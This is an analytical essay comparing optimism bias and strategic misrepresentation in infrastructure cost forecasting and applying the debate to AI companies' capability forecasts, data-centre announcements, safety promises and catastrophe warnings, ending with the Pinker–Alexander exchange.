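# Optimism bias or strategic misrepresentation? The dispute over explaining AI companies by individual psychology

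## Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation in large construction projects

People who worry about AI companies (here, the firms that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) often explain the companies' conduct by psychology. They argue that developers underrate the dangers of their own work because of cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in ordinary people. A typical list, which an AI safety researcher drew up in 2018 and published some years later, includes the illusion of control, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course because of what one has already put into it) and optimism bias. According to this argument, developers might think their own system safer than other people's, or accept that it could hurt somebody without imagining that it could hurt them.

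The usual reply to explaining a company by individual psychology is that its forecasts raise money and win approval, so it may publish an optimistic forecast without believing it. A record of forecasts can also look optimistic even if nobody was biased or lied. AI projects are poor evidence for settling the dispute because few have a recorded forecast that can be compared with a finished result. Hundreds of such forecasts exist for railways, bridges and roads, and transport researchers have been arguing over them for more than twenty years.

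### Sincere error

Optimism bias here means a sincere tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants. The planning fallacy is the narrower tendency to underestimate the time, cost or risk of one's own project, even when one knows that similar projects overran. *Backward planning*, an experimental paper on how people predict completion times, treats the planning fallacy as a form of optimistic bias.

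In the best-known demonstration, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students predicted an average of 34 days from the call but took about 55, and 70% missed their own date. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real gap was wider. The interviewer also asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half of the students met that date.

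No one paid the students to predict an early date, so they had no obvious reason to lie. In later experiments in the same series, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans and little about how earlier work had gone. When the experimenters told students to connect past experience with the present task, the optimism disappeared. Observers who predicted someone else's completion time guessed too late.

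Buehler and colleagues opened their paper with railways, stadiums and the Sydney Opera House, and granted that the promoters of such projects may deliberately mislead. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate slanting of a forecast to win approval, money or advantage. Comparing budgets with final costs does not show whether an overrun came from strategic misrepresentation or the planning fallacy.

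### Error or lie: the 2002 study

*Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) tried to distinguish optimism bias from strategic misrepresentation using a large sample. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, and his coauthors spent four years collecting data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries, finished between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion in total. For each project, they calculated how far the final cost differed from the construction budget at the time of the decision to build, in constant prices and as a percentage of that budget. Final cost exceeded the budget in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%.

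| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

Rail overran by more than twice as much as road, a statistically significant difference. Bridges and tunnels fell in between, but their overruns varied too much to establish that ranking statistically. The sample consists of projects with usable accounts, and the researchers conceded that it probably does not represent all projects. They thought the true overruns were larger, since managers with embarrassing records have a reason to withhold their accounts.

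Flyvbjerg and colleagues then considered four kinds of explanation. They rejected technical explanations, which attribute errors to poor data, imperfect methods and the difficulty of prediction. They argued that honest mistakes should be overestimates about as often as underestimates, and should shrink as methods improve.

Economic explanations start from who gains when a project goes ahead. Engineers and contractors get work, and American cities compete with one another for limited federal transit grants. Some promoters instead defend low budgets as serving the public interest, saying they keep contractors thrifty. This argument resembles the economist Albert Hirschman's "hiding hand", the idea that underestimating difficulties can get good projects started. The 2002 paper rejects the promoters' argument because a project with a falsely low budget can displace a better one.

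According to political explanations, promoters deliberately skew forecasts to get their projects approved. For this, the study relied on the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who had interviewed American transit planners in the 1980s. Several told him they had to "cook" their numbers. One had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician.

The researchers admitted that a psychological explanation, sincere optimism, would produce the pattern they had found, but they rejected it because people learn. A beginner might be too hopeful once or twice, but overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, and the forecasters "would indeed have to be an optimistic bunch" to keep fooling themselves for that long. Strong incentives and weak penalties seemed a better explanation. In the abstract, they conclude that strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", explains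 the record best, though they disclaim any final proof in the body of the article.

### Does 70 years without improvement point to lying?

The argument depends heavily on that step, which is weaker than it looks. The claim that nothing improved comes from a test of whether overruns changed with the year of the decision to build. Only 111 of the 258 projects had a usable date, and the test gave p = 0.22. A second test, on the year of completion for 246 projects, gave p = 0.28. Neither test found a significant trend, but with data this scattered, they could easily have missed a real one. As a rough guide, if the 111 projects were split into an earlier and a later half, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, the halves would have to differ by about 14 points, half the overall average overrun, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

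Even if there was no improvement, the argument holds only if sincere bias fades with experience, and the planning fallacy is by definition a bias that persists despite experience. In a class survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported that about two thirds of their past projects had finished later than they expected. Buehler and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which people kept overestimating how much they could get done despite repeated evidence to the contrary.

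If forecasters should have learned within 70 years that their budgets were too low, the ministries and voters who paid should have learned it too. Lying would then gain nothing, because everyone would discount the forecasts. An explanation based on lying therefore has to account for why the lies kept working. Perhaps the officials who approve projects also want them built, or will have left office by the time the overruns have to be paid.

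### Incentives and learning: the 2009 grid

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, approached that question as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts for another while having different interests and better information. Their example of a city tunnel involves three such relationships. Taxpayers rely on the state government, the state relies on the local government that proposes the tunnel, and the local government relies on planners and contractors who would like to be hired again. Elections come about every four years, while a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from first plans to opening.

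By now the authors were asking where each explanation should dominate, rather than which one was right. They argued that deception requires incentives to mislead, and that delusion, their word for sincere error, is most likely where forecasters get little clear feedback.

| | Good conditions for learning | Poor conditions for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives aligned | Weather forecasts: little error of either kind | Start-ups: delusion |
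| Incentives misaligned | Release dates of computer games: deception | One-off concert halls and stadiums: both |

Meteorologists find out the next day whether they were right and gain nothing by lying. Founders who own most of their company mainly hurt themselves with a rosy forecast, but they get little practice; by the paper's figures a third of entrepreneurs regard success as certain, in a field where over 80% fail. Game companies release titles often enough to know how long the work takes, and still announce dates they do not keep, so that customers will hold off buying a rival's game. A city builds a concert hall once, and its promoters need the money approved. (Where an AI company belongs depends largely on who pays when its forecasts fail.)

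The grid is more a set of predictions than a finding, since nobody measured where its examples belong. One comparison comes close to a test. A RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco, found that they cost more than twice the initial estimate. Forecasts were more accurate for ordinary plants, which the same firms build more often. The owners and their incentives are much the same in both cases, so the difference plausibly comes from learning, although new technology is also harder to price.

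Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Unfittest*, reported that rail passenger numbers were 51.4% below forecast on average, while road traffic was 9.5% above. Rail promoters have more reason to exaggerate, because rail projects compete for discretionary grants while road money tends to arrive in blocks. But rail projects are also rarer, so promoters have fewer past projects to learn from, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of incentives from that of inexperience.

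Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, provide more direct evidence by gathering the stated reasons for wrong traffic forecasts on 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" were given as a main cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Managers gave the reasons for some projects, but for others the data mix statements from managers and outside researchers that cannot be separated, so the 25% should not be read as a count of confessions.

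Interviews can show what a forecaster believed at the time, which a table of overruns cannot. Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport schemes. One planner described often knowing the real costs ("You know that the budget is too low") but finding it difficult to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. A project manager spoke of a grey zone in which consultants keep doubtful projects alive because they need the business. These statements establish that some forecasters knew their figures were wrong, but a few quotations can't show how many did.

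The remedy that came out of the same British work is named after optimism bias, the innocent explanation. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, advised the UK Department for Transport to add an "optimism bias uplift" to every budget. The method is reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar finished projects. A funder willing to accept a 50% chance of an overrun would add 15% to a road budget and 40% to a rail budget, while one willing to accept only a 20% chance would add 32% and 57%. Because the correction uses only past results, it works the same whether the planner was optimistic or lying. A finance ministry can therefore correct a budget without knowing which explanation is true, but the success of an uplift isn't evidence for either one.

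Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation can both distort the same budget, as the Sydney Opera House suggests. The published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and the final cost was 102 million, an overrun of 1,400%. According to Kim Utzon, the architect's son, politicians had announced one eighth of the real budget to get the building approved. If so, most of the overrun came from deliberate understatement, but even the real budget was too low by nearly half the final cost. Utzon was defending his father, who had taken the blame, so his account deserves some caution.

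The 2009 paper calls delusion and deception "complementary rather than alternative explanations". That is a considerable change from 2002, when Flyvbjerg and two other coauthors rejected optimism as a primary cause. The overruns had not changed in between, but the interviews, the stated causes and the framework were new.

### Overruns without bias or lies

Both positions assume that someone slanted the forecasts, knowingly or not. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that a selection effect can produce overruns and shortfalls even when no one does, because only the projects with favourable forecasts are chosen and observed.

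Suppose six proposed projects would each deliver a benefit of 100. The forecasters are honest and competent, but the future is uncertain, so their forecasts are 70, 80, 90, 110, 120 and 130, which average 100. A government funds every project with a forecast of at least 110. These three projects have an average forecast of 120 but deliver only 100 each, so an auditor finds that benefits were overestimated in every funded project. The other three are never built, so nobody finds out that their forecasts were too low by just as much. If the government responds by requiring a forecast of at least 130, the apparent bias gets worse, because the only funded project falls short by 30.

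The general version does not need equal payoffs or a sharp cutoff. Write X for a project's true payoff and Y for its forecast, and let the forecasts be right on average across all candidates, so that E[Y − X] = 0. If a higher forecast makes funding at all more likely, then under mild assumptions E[Y − X | funded] > 0. Funded projects disappoint on average. (Choosing by forecast still beats choosing at random, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts.)

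The selection model removes the main support for the 2002 argument against technical explanations, which was the claim that honest errors would scatter evenly around zero. They would do so among all proposals, but not among those that got built. The model also offers another explanation for the rail and road figures. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors took competition for grants as a motive to exaggerate, but in the model stiffer competition produces larger overruns even when every forecaster is honest.

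To test how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated selection from the 461 road and rail investments shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 30%, the chosen projects overran by about 15%. At 0.5, the overrun was about 30%, slightly above the 28% average in the 2002 study, so selection could in principle account for that whole average.

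It is less clear whether selection does explain the errors. The model applies only if forecasts influence decisions, and studies in Norway and Sweden disagree about how much benefit-cost ratios do. Rail ridership forecasts look especially hard to explain this way because they were about 106% too high on average. A simulation that funded only a tenth of the candidates, with errors of 0.4, produced benefit forecasts almost 30% too high. Much noisier forecasts or much stricter selection might close that gap, but selection does not account for planners who report that they knew the budget was too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau write that there is substantial evidence of deception, and that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not its conclusion.

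### The later quarrel, and the Swedish data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) then made a harsher attack in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, calling the choice between error and lie a "false dichotomy" and likening the 2002 conclusions to fake news. They blamed overruns on changes of scope and the complexity of large construction projects, and wanted to measure overruns from the budget at contract signing, by which time estimates have usually risen. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, extended the attack to the planning fallacy, attributing the evidence for it to artifacts of method.

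Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied to the 2018 paper in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They defended the earlier baseline because it shows what decision makers knew when they approved a project, which seems right if the question is how good the decision was. They pointed out that the 2002 article had admitted its sample was unrepresentative. They agreed that scope changes, but said that planners keep underestimating how much and that the root cause is "human bias, psychological and political". They answered the charge of a false dichotomy by quoting their own 2009 line about complementary explanations. That line fairly describes their view since 2009, but it is generous to an article with "Error or Lie?" in its title. They also repeated the claim that honest errors should be close to random, an inference that Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown to be invalid five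 years earlier.

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) provides the most useful later evidence on when costs rise. Eliasson works at a university and at the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the projects studied. The paper tracks Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimates rose by almost 60% on average between that first appearance and readiness to build, but a minority of projects accounted for most of the increase, and half rose by 20% or less. Costs rose very little after the formal go-ahead. Across 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the go-ahead estimate by 4% on average, with a median of 1%.

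Swedish forecasters look nearly unbiased when measured at the official moment of decision. But the government almost never cancels a project once it is in the plan, so in practice it decides years earlier, using the rough figures. Eliasson sees little reason for the Transport Administration to distort those figures, since its total budget does not depend on them. Outside promoters of a particular line or bypass do have a reason, and the government sometimes orders a project into the plan before anyone has studied its costs in detail. Eliasson concludes that nobody knows whether optimism bias contributes much to overruns.

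## What incentives explain about AI companies' forecasts and warnings

A finding about individuals may not apply to the company that employs them, because an organisation can catch its members' errors before they cause damage. Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman argued this in their 1998 paper "Cognitive Repairs", which Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair* summarises. Critics of the psychology of bias had long asked how we got to the moon if we are so stupid. The three replied that an organisation, NASA, got there rather than individuals.

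The proposed repairs are mostly simple routines. Toyota taught workers to ask "why?" five times before settling on the cause of a breakdown, since people tend to stop at the first plausible answer. At Bridgestone, a dozen people from different parts of a factory watched a new machine for four hours and listed 63 potential dangers. A company that checked its forecasts with similar routines could publish realistic dates even if its engineers were very optimistic.

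Klayman also warned that organisations can make such problems much worse. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators partly blamed NASA's own "optimistic organizational thinking". It is hard to tell how often organisations have this effect. *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions*, a review of experiments, also notes a lack of studies that compare remedies with each other.

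### When denial spreads

*Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models how a whole organisation can come to ignore bad news that every member has seen. People work on a joint project, and each decides whether to keep putting in effort, which is worth more if the news about the project is good. Each member's payoff depends partly on their own effort and partly on everyone else's. Members also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. Someone who gets bad news can therefore face it and stop, or explain it away, feel better for a while and carry on with a failing project.

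The choice depends on what colleagues do. If θ_L is positive, colleagues who carry on regardless still do some good, which makes the bad news easier to accept. If θ_L is negative, they are making things worse, so the truth is more painful and the temptation to look away grows. Denial is contagious, in other words, when other people's denial harms you. It can take over an entire group if

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

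The left side is the motive for denial that a member would have anyway, and the right side is the harm that the others' delusion does to him. When the condition holds, and members care about hopeful feelings to the right degree, two outcomes are stable: everybody faces the news, or nobody does. Suppose θ_H is 10, θ_L is −5 and good news has a probability of 0.8. The left side is then 3. If 80% of a member's payoff depends on the others, the right side is 4 and collective denial is possible. If only 40% does, the right side is 2 and the condition fails.

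Bénabou concluded that the ventures most at risk use a new, complex technology, are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and have members who cannot easily leave. He also showed that subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' realism or denial. AI companies fit the description of the technology well, but they fit the condition about leaving less well, because AI researchers can find other jobs. Changing jobs would not let them escape a global catastrophe, though, and Bénabou counts problems on that scale, such as global warming, among the cases with no easy exit.

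### One company, two audiences

Repairs and denial both concern what people inside a company believe. A published forecast may differ from those beliefs because the company is also addressing investors, recruits, rivals and regulators, who do not all want to hear the same thing.

Two statements from Google DeepMind in late 2026 show the difficulty. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model, recorded "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that some components were becoming automated but humans remained involved. AI was making 91.3% of the lab's code changes by September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Yet only 11.9% of code submissions went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

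Then, on November 29, the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had led DeepMind since August. Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers more ordinary work than an AI system rebuilding itself unaided. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, the Taiwanese reporter 羅敏庭 (2026) lists writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results, and adds that Kavukcuoglu did not intend to remove human oversight entirely.

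Both statements could be true. The October finding compares the pace of progress with its earlier pace, while the November one can be read as comparing it with what the lab would have managed without AI. Suppose AI makes a fifth of the development cycle five times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, which includes training runs and data-centre construction. The whole cycle then takes 84% of its former time (0.8 + 0.2/5). If research problems also get harder as the easy ones run out, the time saved might only be enough to keep progress at its earlier pace.

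The two accounts still conflict somewhat. Decrypt reported in October that Google had credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, whereas Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the recent gains. Google and Kavukcuoglu may have meant different models, since Google released another on November 18.

Each statement also suited its audience. A sudden acceleration would alarm people who read a safety report but impress people who read an interview in a financial newspaper. Kavukcuoglu also had something to prove, because DeepMind had lost ground to its rivals and missed three release deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. These incentives don't make either statement false. DeepMind could largely settle the matter by publishing the same internal measurements through November, with an estimate of what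 the pace would have been without AI help.

### Capability dates, safety promises and data centres

AI companies make several kinds of forecast, which fall into more than one cell of the incentives-and-learning grid that Flyvbjerg and colleagues drew up for construction.

| Forecast | Gain from a rosy version | Feedback on past forecasts | Error the grid predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a new AI capability | Investment, recruits | Quick for coding, none yet for superintelligence | Deception, joined by delusion for distant dates |
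| Promise to solve a safety problem | Goodwill of staff and regulators | Almost none | Delusion and deception |
| Announcement of a data centre | Capital | Fairly good | Deception |
| Builder's schedule for a data centre | Little, if the builder pays for delay | Fairly good | Little of either |

Predictions of when AI will reach a given capability fit the grid least well. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The software industry as a whole did not reach that share on time. But 虎嗅网 reports that by autumn 2026 AI was writing between 80% and 90% of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a similar share at DeepMind. Anyone who had dismissed the prediction as a sales pitch would have been right about the date for the industry but badly wrong about the direction of change. Many outside forecasters, who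 had nothing to sell, have expected too little from AI. A forecaster with a motive to exaggerate is likely to predict too much, but an exaggerated forecast can still be closer to the truth than a disinterested one.

Safety promises raise a different problem because the company partly controls whether they come true. In July 2023 OpenAI set out to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning making AI far smarter than people act as intended, within four years. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised share. The four years run until July 2027, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But if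 the account of the computing power is right, the shortfall is weak evidence for or against optimism bias, because OpenAI chose to use resources it already had elsewhere rather than making a forecasting error, such as underestimating the cost of a bridge.

The construction findings apply most directly to data centres. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), by two analysts at the research firm GlobalData, counted 583 projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 526 of them had not reached construction, and the analysts rated only 31 of those as highly likely to do so. But many of these projects were not yet due to start, since a data centre typically takes two to three years to permit, power and build. The more significant finding is that 149 projects announced in 2023 had not begun either.

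Stargate, the $500 billion venture of OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, has halted planned sites in Britain and Norway. Oracle has moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028. The MEED analysts say that technology companies pitched projects of unprecedented size partly to raise capital, which is a motive for strategic misrepresentation. They also list shortages of grid connections, chips and electricians, which could delay projects that were scheduled honestly, so their figures can't show whether a delayed project's original schedule was a misrepresentation or an honest forecast.

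Atif Ansar, one of Flyvbjerg's coauthors on the 2018 reply to critics, attributes data centre delays to sincere error. In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, Ansar says that nine in ten data centres finish late and that the average delay is 34%. Ansar blames "our human biases toward poor estimation", arguing that builders already know how long power and equipment take to arrive. Ansar's company sells software for better schedules, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

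Still, a late builder can lose its tenants and owe penalties, and by Ansar's account a three-month delay can wipe out a project's net present value. Builders also repeatedly put up similar buildings. The grid would therefore place them alongside weather forecasters, yet they are nearly always late. Perhaps the penalties are weaker than Ansar suggests, or buildings change too fast for experience to help. Selection could also explain the delays without anyone being biased, if customers tend to hire whichever builder offers the earliest date.

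### Companies that warn of catastrophe

AI companies are suspected of making things sound better than they are, but some also say that their products might kill everyone. Neither optimism bias nor ordinary salesmanship obviously predicts such warnings. In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all joined calls to slow AI development.

Critics have suggested several self-interested motives for AI companies' warnings. One is to promote the product, since a warning that software could end humanity also implies that it is capable enough to do office work. Another is regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes rules to its own advantage. If AI is so dangerous, governments might decide that only a few large companies should be trusted with it. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*,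 argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from data centres and military AI. She points to the timing, since the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe and says their warnings are convenient either way. That makes her argument hard to refute, but it doesn't explain why the executives give the warnings, since many sincere statements are also convenient. The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that insiders believe every word of the warnings, that outsiders don't have to, and that the warnings still produce another round of marketing hype.

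In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the sales-pitch, distraction and capture stories all "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's evidence from outside experts is a survey of AI researchers and the public warnings that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern AI, began making in 2023. Hinton left Google to do so. This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as marketing, but weaker evidence about why a company publicises it, since a company can make use of a worry that others hold honestly.

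Alexander's evidence from before the companies existed is stronger, at least for Amodei, who took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. The evidence is less clear-cut for Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, shortly after writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, suspect in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that such statements could by then attract tens of millions of dollars from worried funders.

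As for the plots being dumb, AI shares did fall in September as the warnings multiplied, as Lennard acknowledges. A few days of trading say little about motive, though, and companies do sometimes adopt foolish strategies. It is more useful to ask which rules the companies want. A firm seeking capture should favour rules that burden small rivals more than itself. Amodei has asked Congress for a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. Such a law would fall hardest on whichever company is ahead. It would leave a small start-up alone until the start-up caught up, which is roughly the opposite of what the capture story predicts. (A company can of course propose a law that it does not expect to pass.)

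### What the warnings cost

A company can issue warnings while giving up very little, so the sacrifices it makes because of them are a better sign of sincerity. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

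The two or three days are an estimate of what the world gains from the six-week delay, so they don't show that the delay was only a gesture. Sincerity depends on what Anthropic loses, and in a race a company can lose a lot by pausing yet hardly slow the field, because its rivals keep going. Anthropic's loss is hard to judge from outside. Six weeks without the next model could cost a great deal of revenue, or rather little if the computers did other useful work in the meantime, and a reputation for caution has commercial value too. Someone who thinks rivals would build the technology anyway might also sincerely fear it and still give up only six weeks. The delay is some evidence against pure cynicism, but a cautious company with good public relations might have done the same.

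Individual employees' choices are easier to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, likely giving up millions, and Alexander says there are dozens of others. Karpf replies that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week, but a new salary does not usually replace that much equity. These departures are strong evidence that the people who left were sincere, but weaker evidence about the people who stayed.

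The best evidence in the construction dispute came from planners who admitted in interviews that they knew their budgets were too low. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be statements that carry a legal penalty if false. Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. A senator read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that it might refer to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When another witness objected, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. That is milder than the 2015 line, though hardly a retraction, and perjury law does little to constrain opinions about the future. Share prospectuses are a poor test of warnings, because US law punishes companies for leaving out material risks, so their lawyers list every risk they can. Prospectuses would be a better test of optimism,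 because a company that promises something in interviews but not in its prospectus probably has doubts about it.

Private conversations come closer to the kind of evidence the planners provided. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who presented executives with a plan to avert a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of AI labs. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. If this one participant's recollection is accurate, some people at the company sincerely feared an arms race while others had commercial motives, so there might be no single answer to what "OpenAI" believed in 2017.

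### Belief that pays

The two motives can also occur in one person. A motivated belief is sincere but shaped by what the believer gains from holding it. Bénabou cites an experiment in which people were assigned to be buyers or sellers at a future price. They predicted that price according to their stake in it, even though the experimenters paid them for accuracy. He also cites a study of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. They were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts of unrelated companies, and slower to sell when prices fell, whereas people who were merely deceiving their customers would have kept their own money out of housing.

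Fear of AI is not an obviously profitable belief for AI executives. The more profitable belief is that their own company should build it anyway, so if their beliefs are motivated, this one is the more likely example. Karpf thinks that each of the leading executives has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company building it first. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI researchers now often justify their work by saying that China would otherwise build superintelligence first, which is not what they said when OpenAI began. A reason adopted after the decision is a warning sign of motivated belief, but not a conclusive one, since Chinese companies have become much stronger competitors in the meantime.

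Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that incentives explain most of what the labs do. They accept that cynical reasoning plays a part: an engineer may think that everyone will probably die, that quitting would not change this, and that the salary is excellent. But they consider such explanations "somewhat overdoing things". They note that engineers have often harmed themselves with their own inventions, which benefits nobody. They put more weight on optimism bias and on a culture that has become used to extreme risk. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, while bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years.

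They also suggest a selection effect. Some people in 2015 expected aligning a superintelligence to be very hard, and "None of them founded OpenAI." The founders had heard the arguments and found a way to feel comfortable going ahead, so the leaders of AI companies could be unusually optimistic even if AI researchers in general are not. Individual psychology would then help explain how the companies behave, because it affects who chooses to start them.

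Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some executives only half believe their own warnings. What people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect can differ, and *Making Sense of the Death Race* finds no grief or horror in the way some executives discuss extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is a guess about other people's minds. People also discuss terrible things calmly for many reasons. The housing study shows how one might check, because it looked at what managers did with their own savings instead of asking what they thought of the market.

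## The charge that people who warn about AI are biased toward pessimism

People who explain AI companies by psychology are often told that the biased ones are those who expect a catastrophe. Critics make this charge in different ways, and each version needs its own evidence. Some say that frightening possibilities distort people's judgement. Others say that warnings bring attention, money and influence. Still others say that a "10% chance of extinction" measures nothing, whatever the motives of the person who gives it.

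### Fear and vivid stories

In 2018, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nobody can calculate the odds of an unprecedented disaster, so a stated risk mostly reflects the confidence of whoever states it. In his view, two biases inflate such figures. Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and negativity bias is the tendency to give bad possibilities more weight than good ones. Pinker added that commentators appear more serious when they spread fear.

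He also worried about what constant warnings do to people. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should therefore focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. That may be a reason to warn people carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

An early reply, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), argued that there is a careful case for AI safety that doesn't depend on cognitive biases, and that a history of mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing every new worry. With extinction, the history is also subject to a selection effect, because a correct alarm would leave nobody to record it. (Warnings of smaller disasters, such as worldwide famine, could have come true in front of everyone, so their failure does count against the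 people who gave them.)

It isn't clear whether these biases make people more or less worried about AI. Films have made robot uprisings vivid, which should inflate fear, but nobody has lived through one, and people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. Some critics use status quo bias, an excessive attachment to things as they are, to explain why people fear new technology, but it could equally explain why people find it hard to believe that a technology will upend their lives. Until somebody measures these biases in the people who are arguing, either side can cite the ones that suit it.

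### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He denied ever calling Alexander names. He stood by his view that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which a paperclip-making AI uses human bodies as raw material. But he said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

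That distinction helps in reading the rest of the exchange, because Pinker's letter went on to make four arguments about AI itself that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. The first is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can grow without limit. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

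Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human level. He added that abilities tend to rise together. The AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, and psychologists have found a similar general factor in humans, other primates and rats.

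Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had discussed whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected they would, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker also said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 got the trophy sum right, and by October 2026, Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

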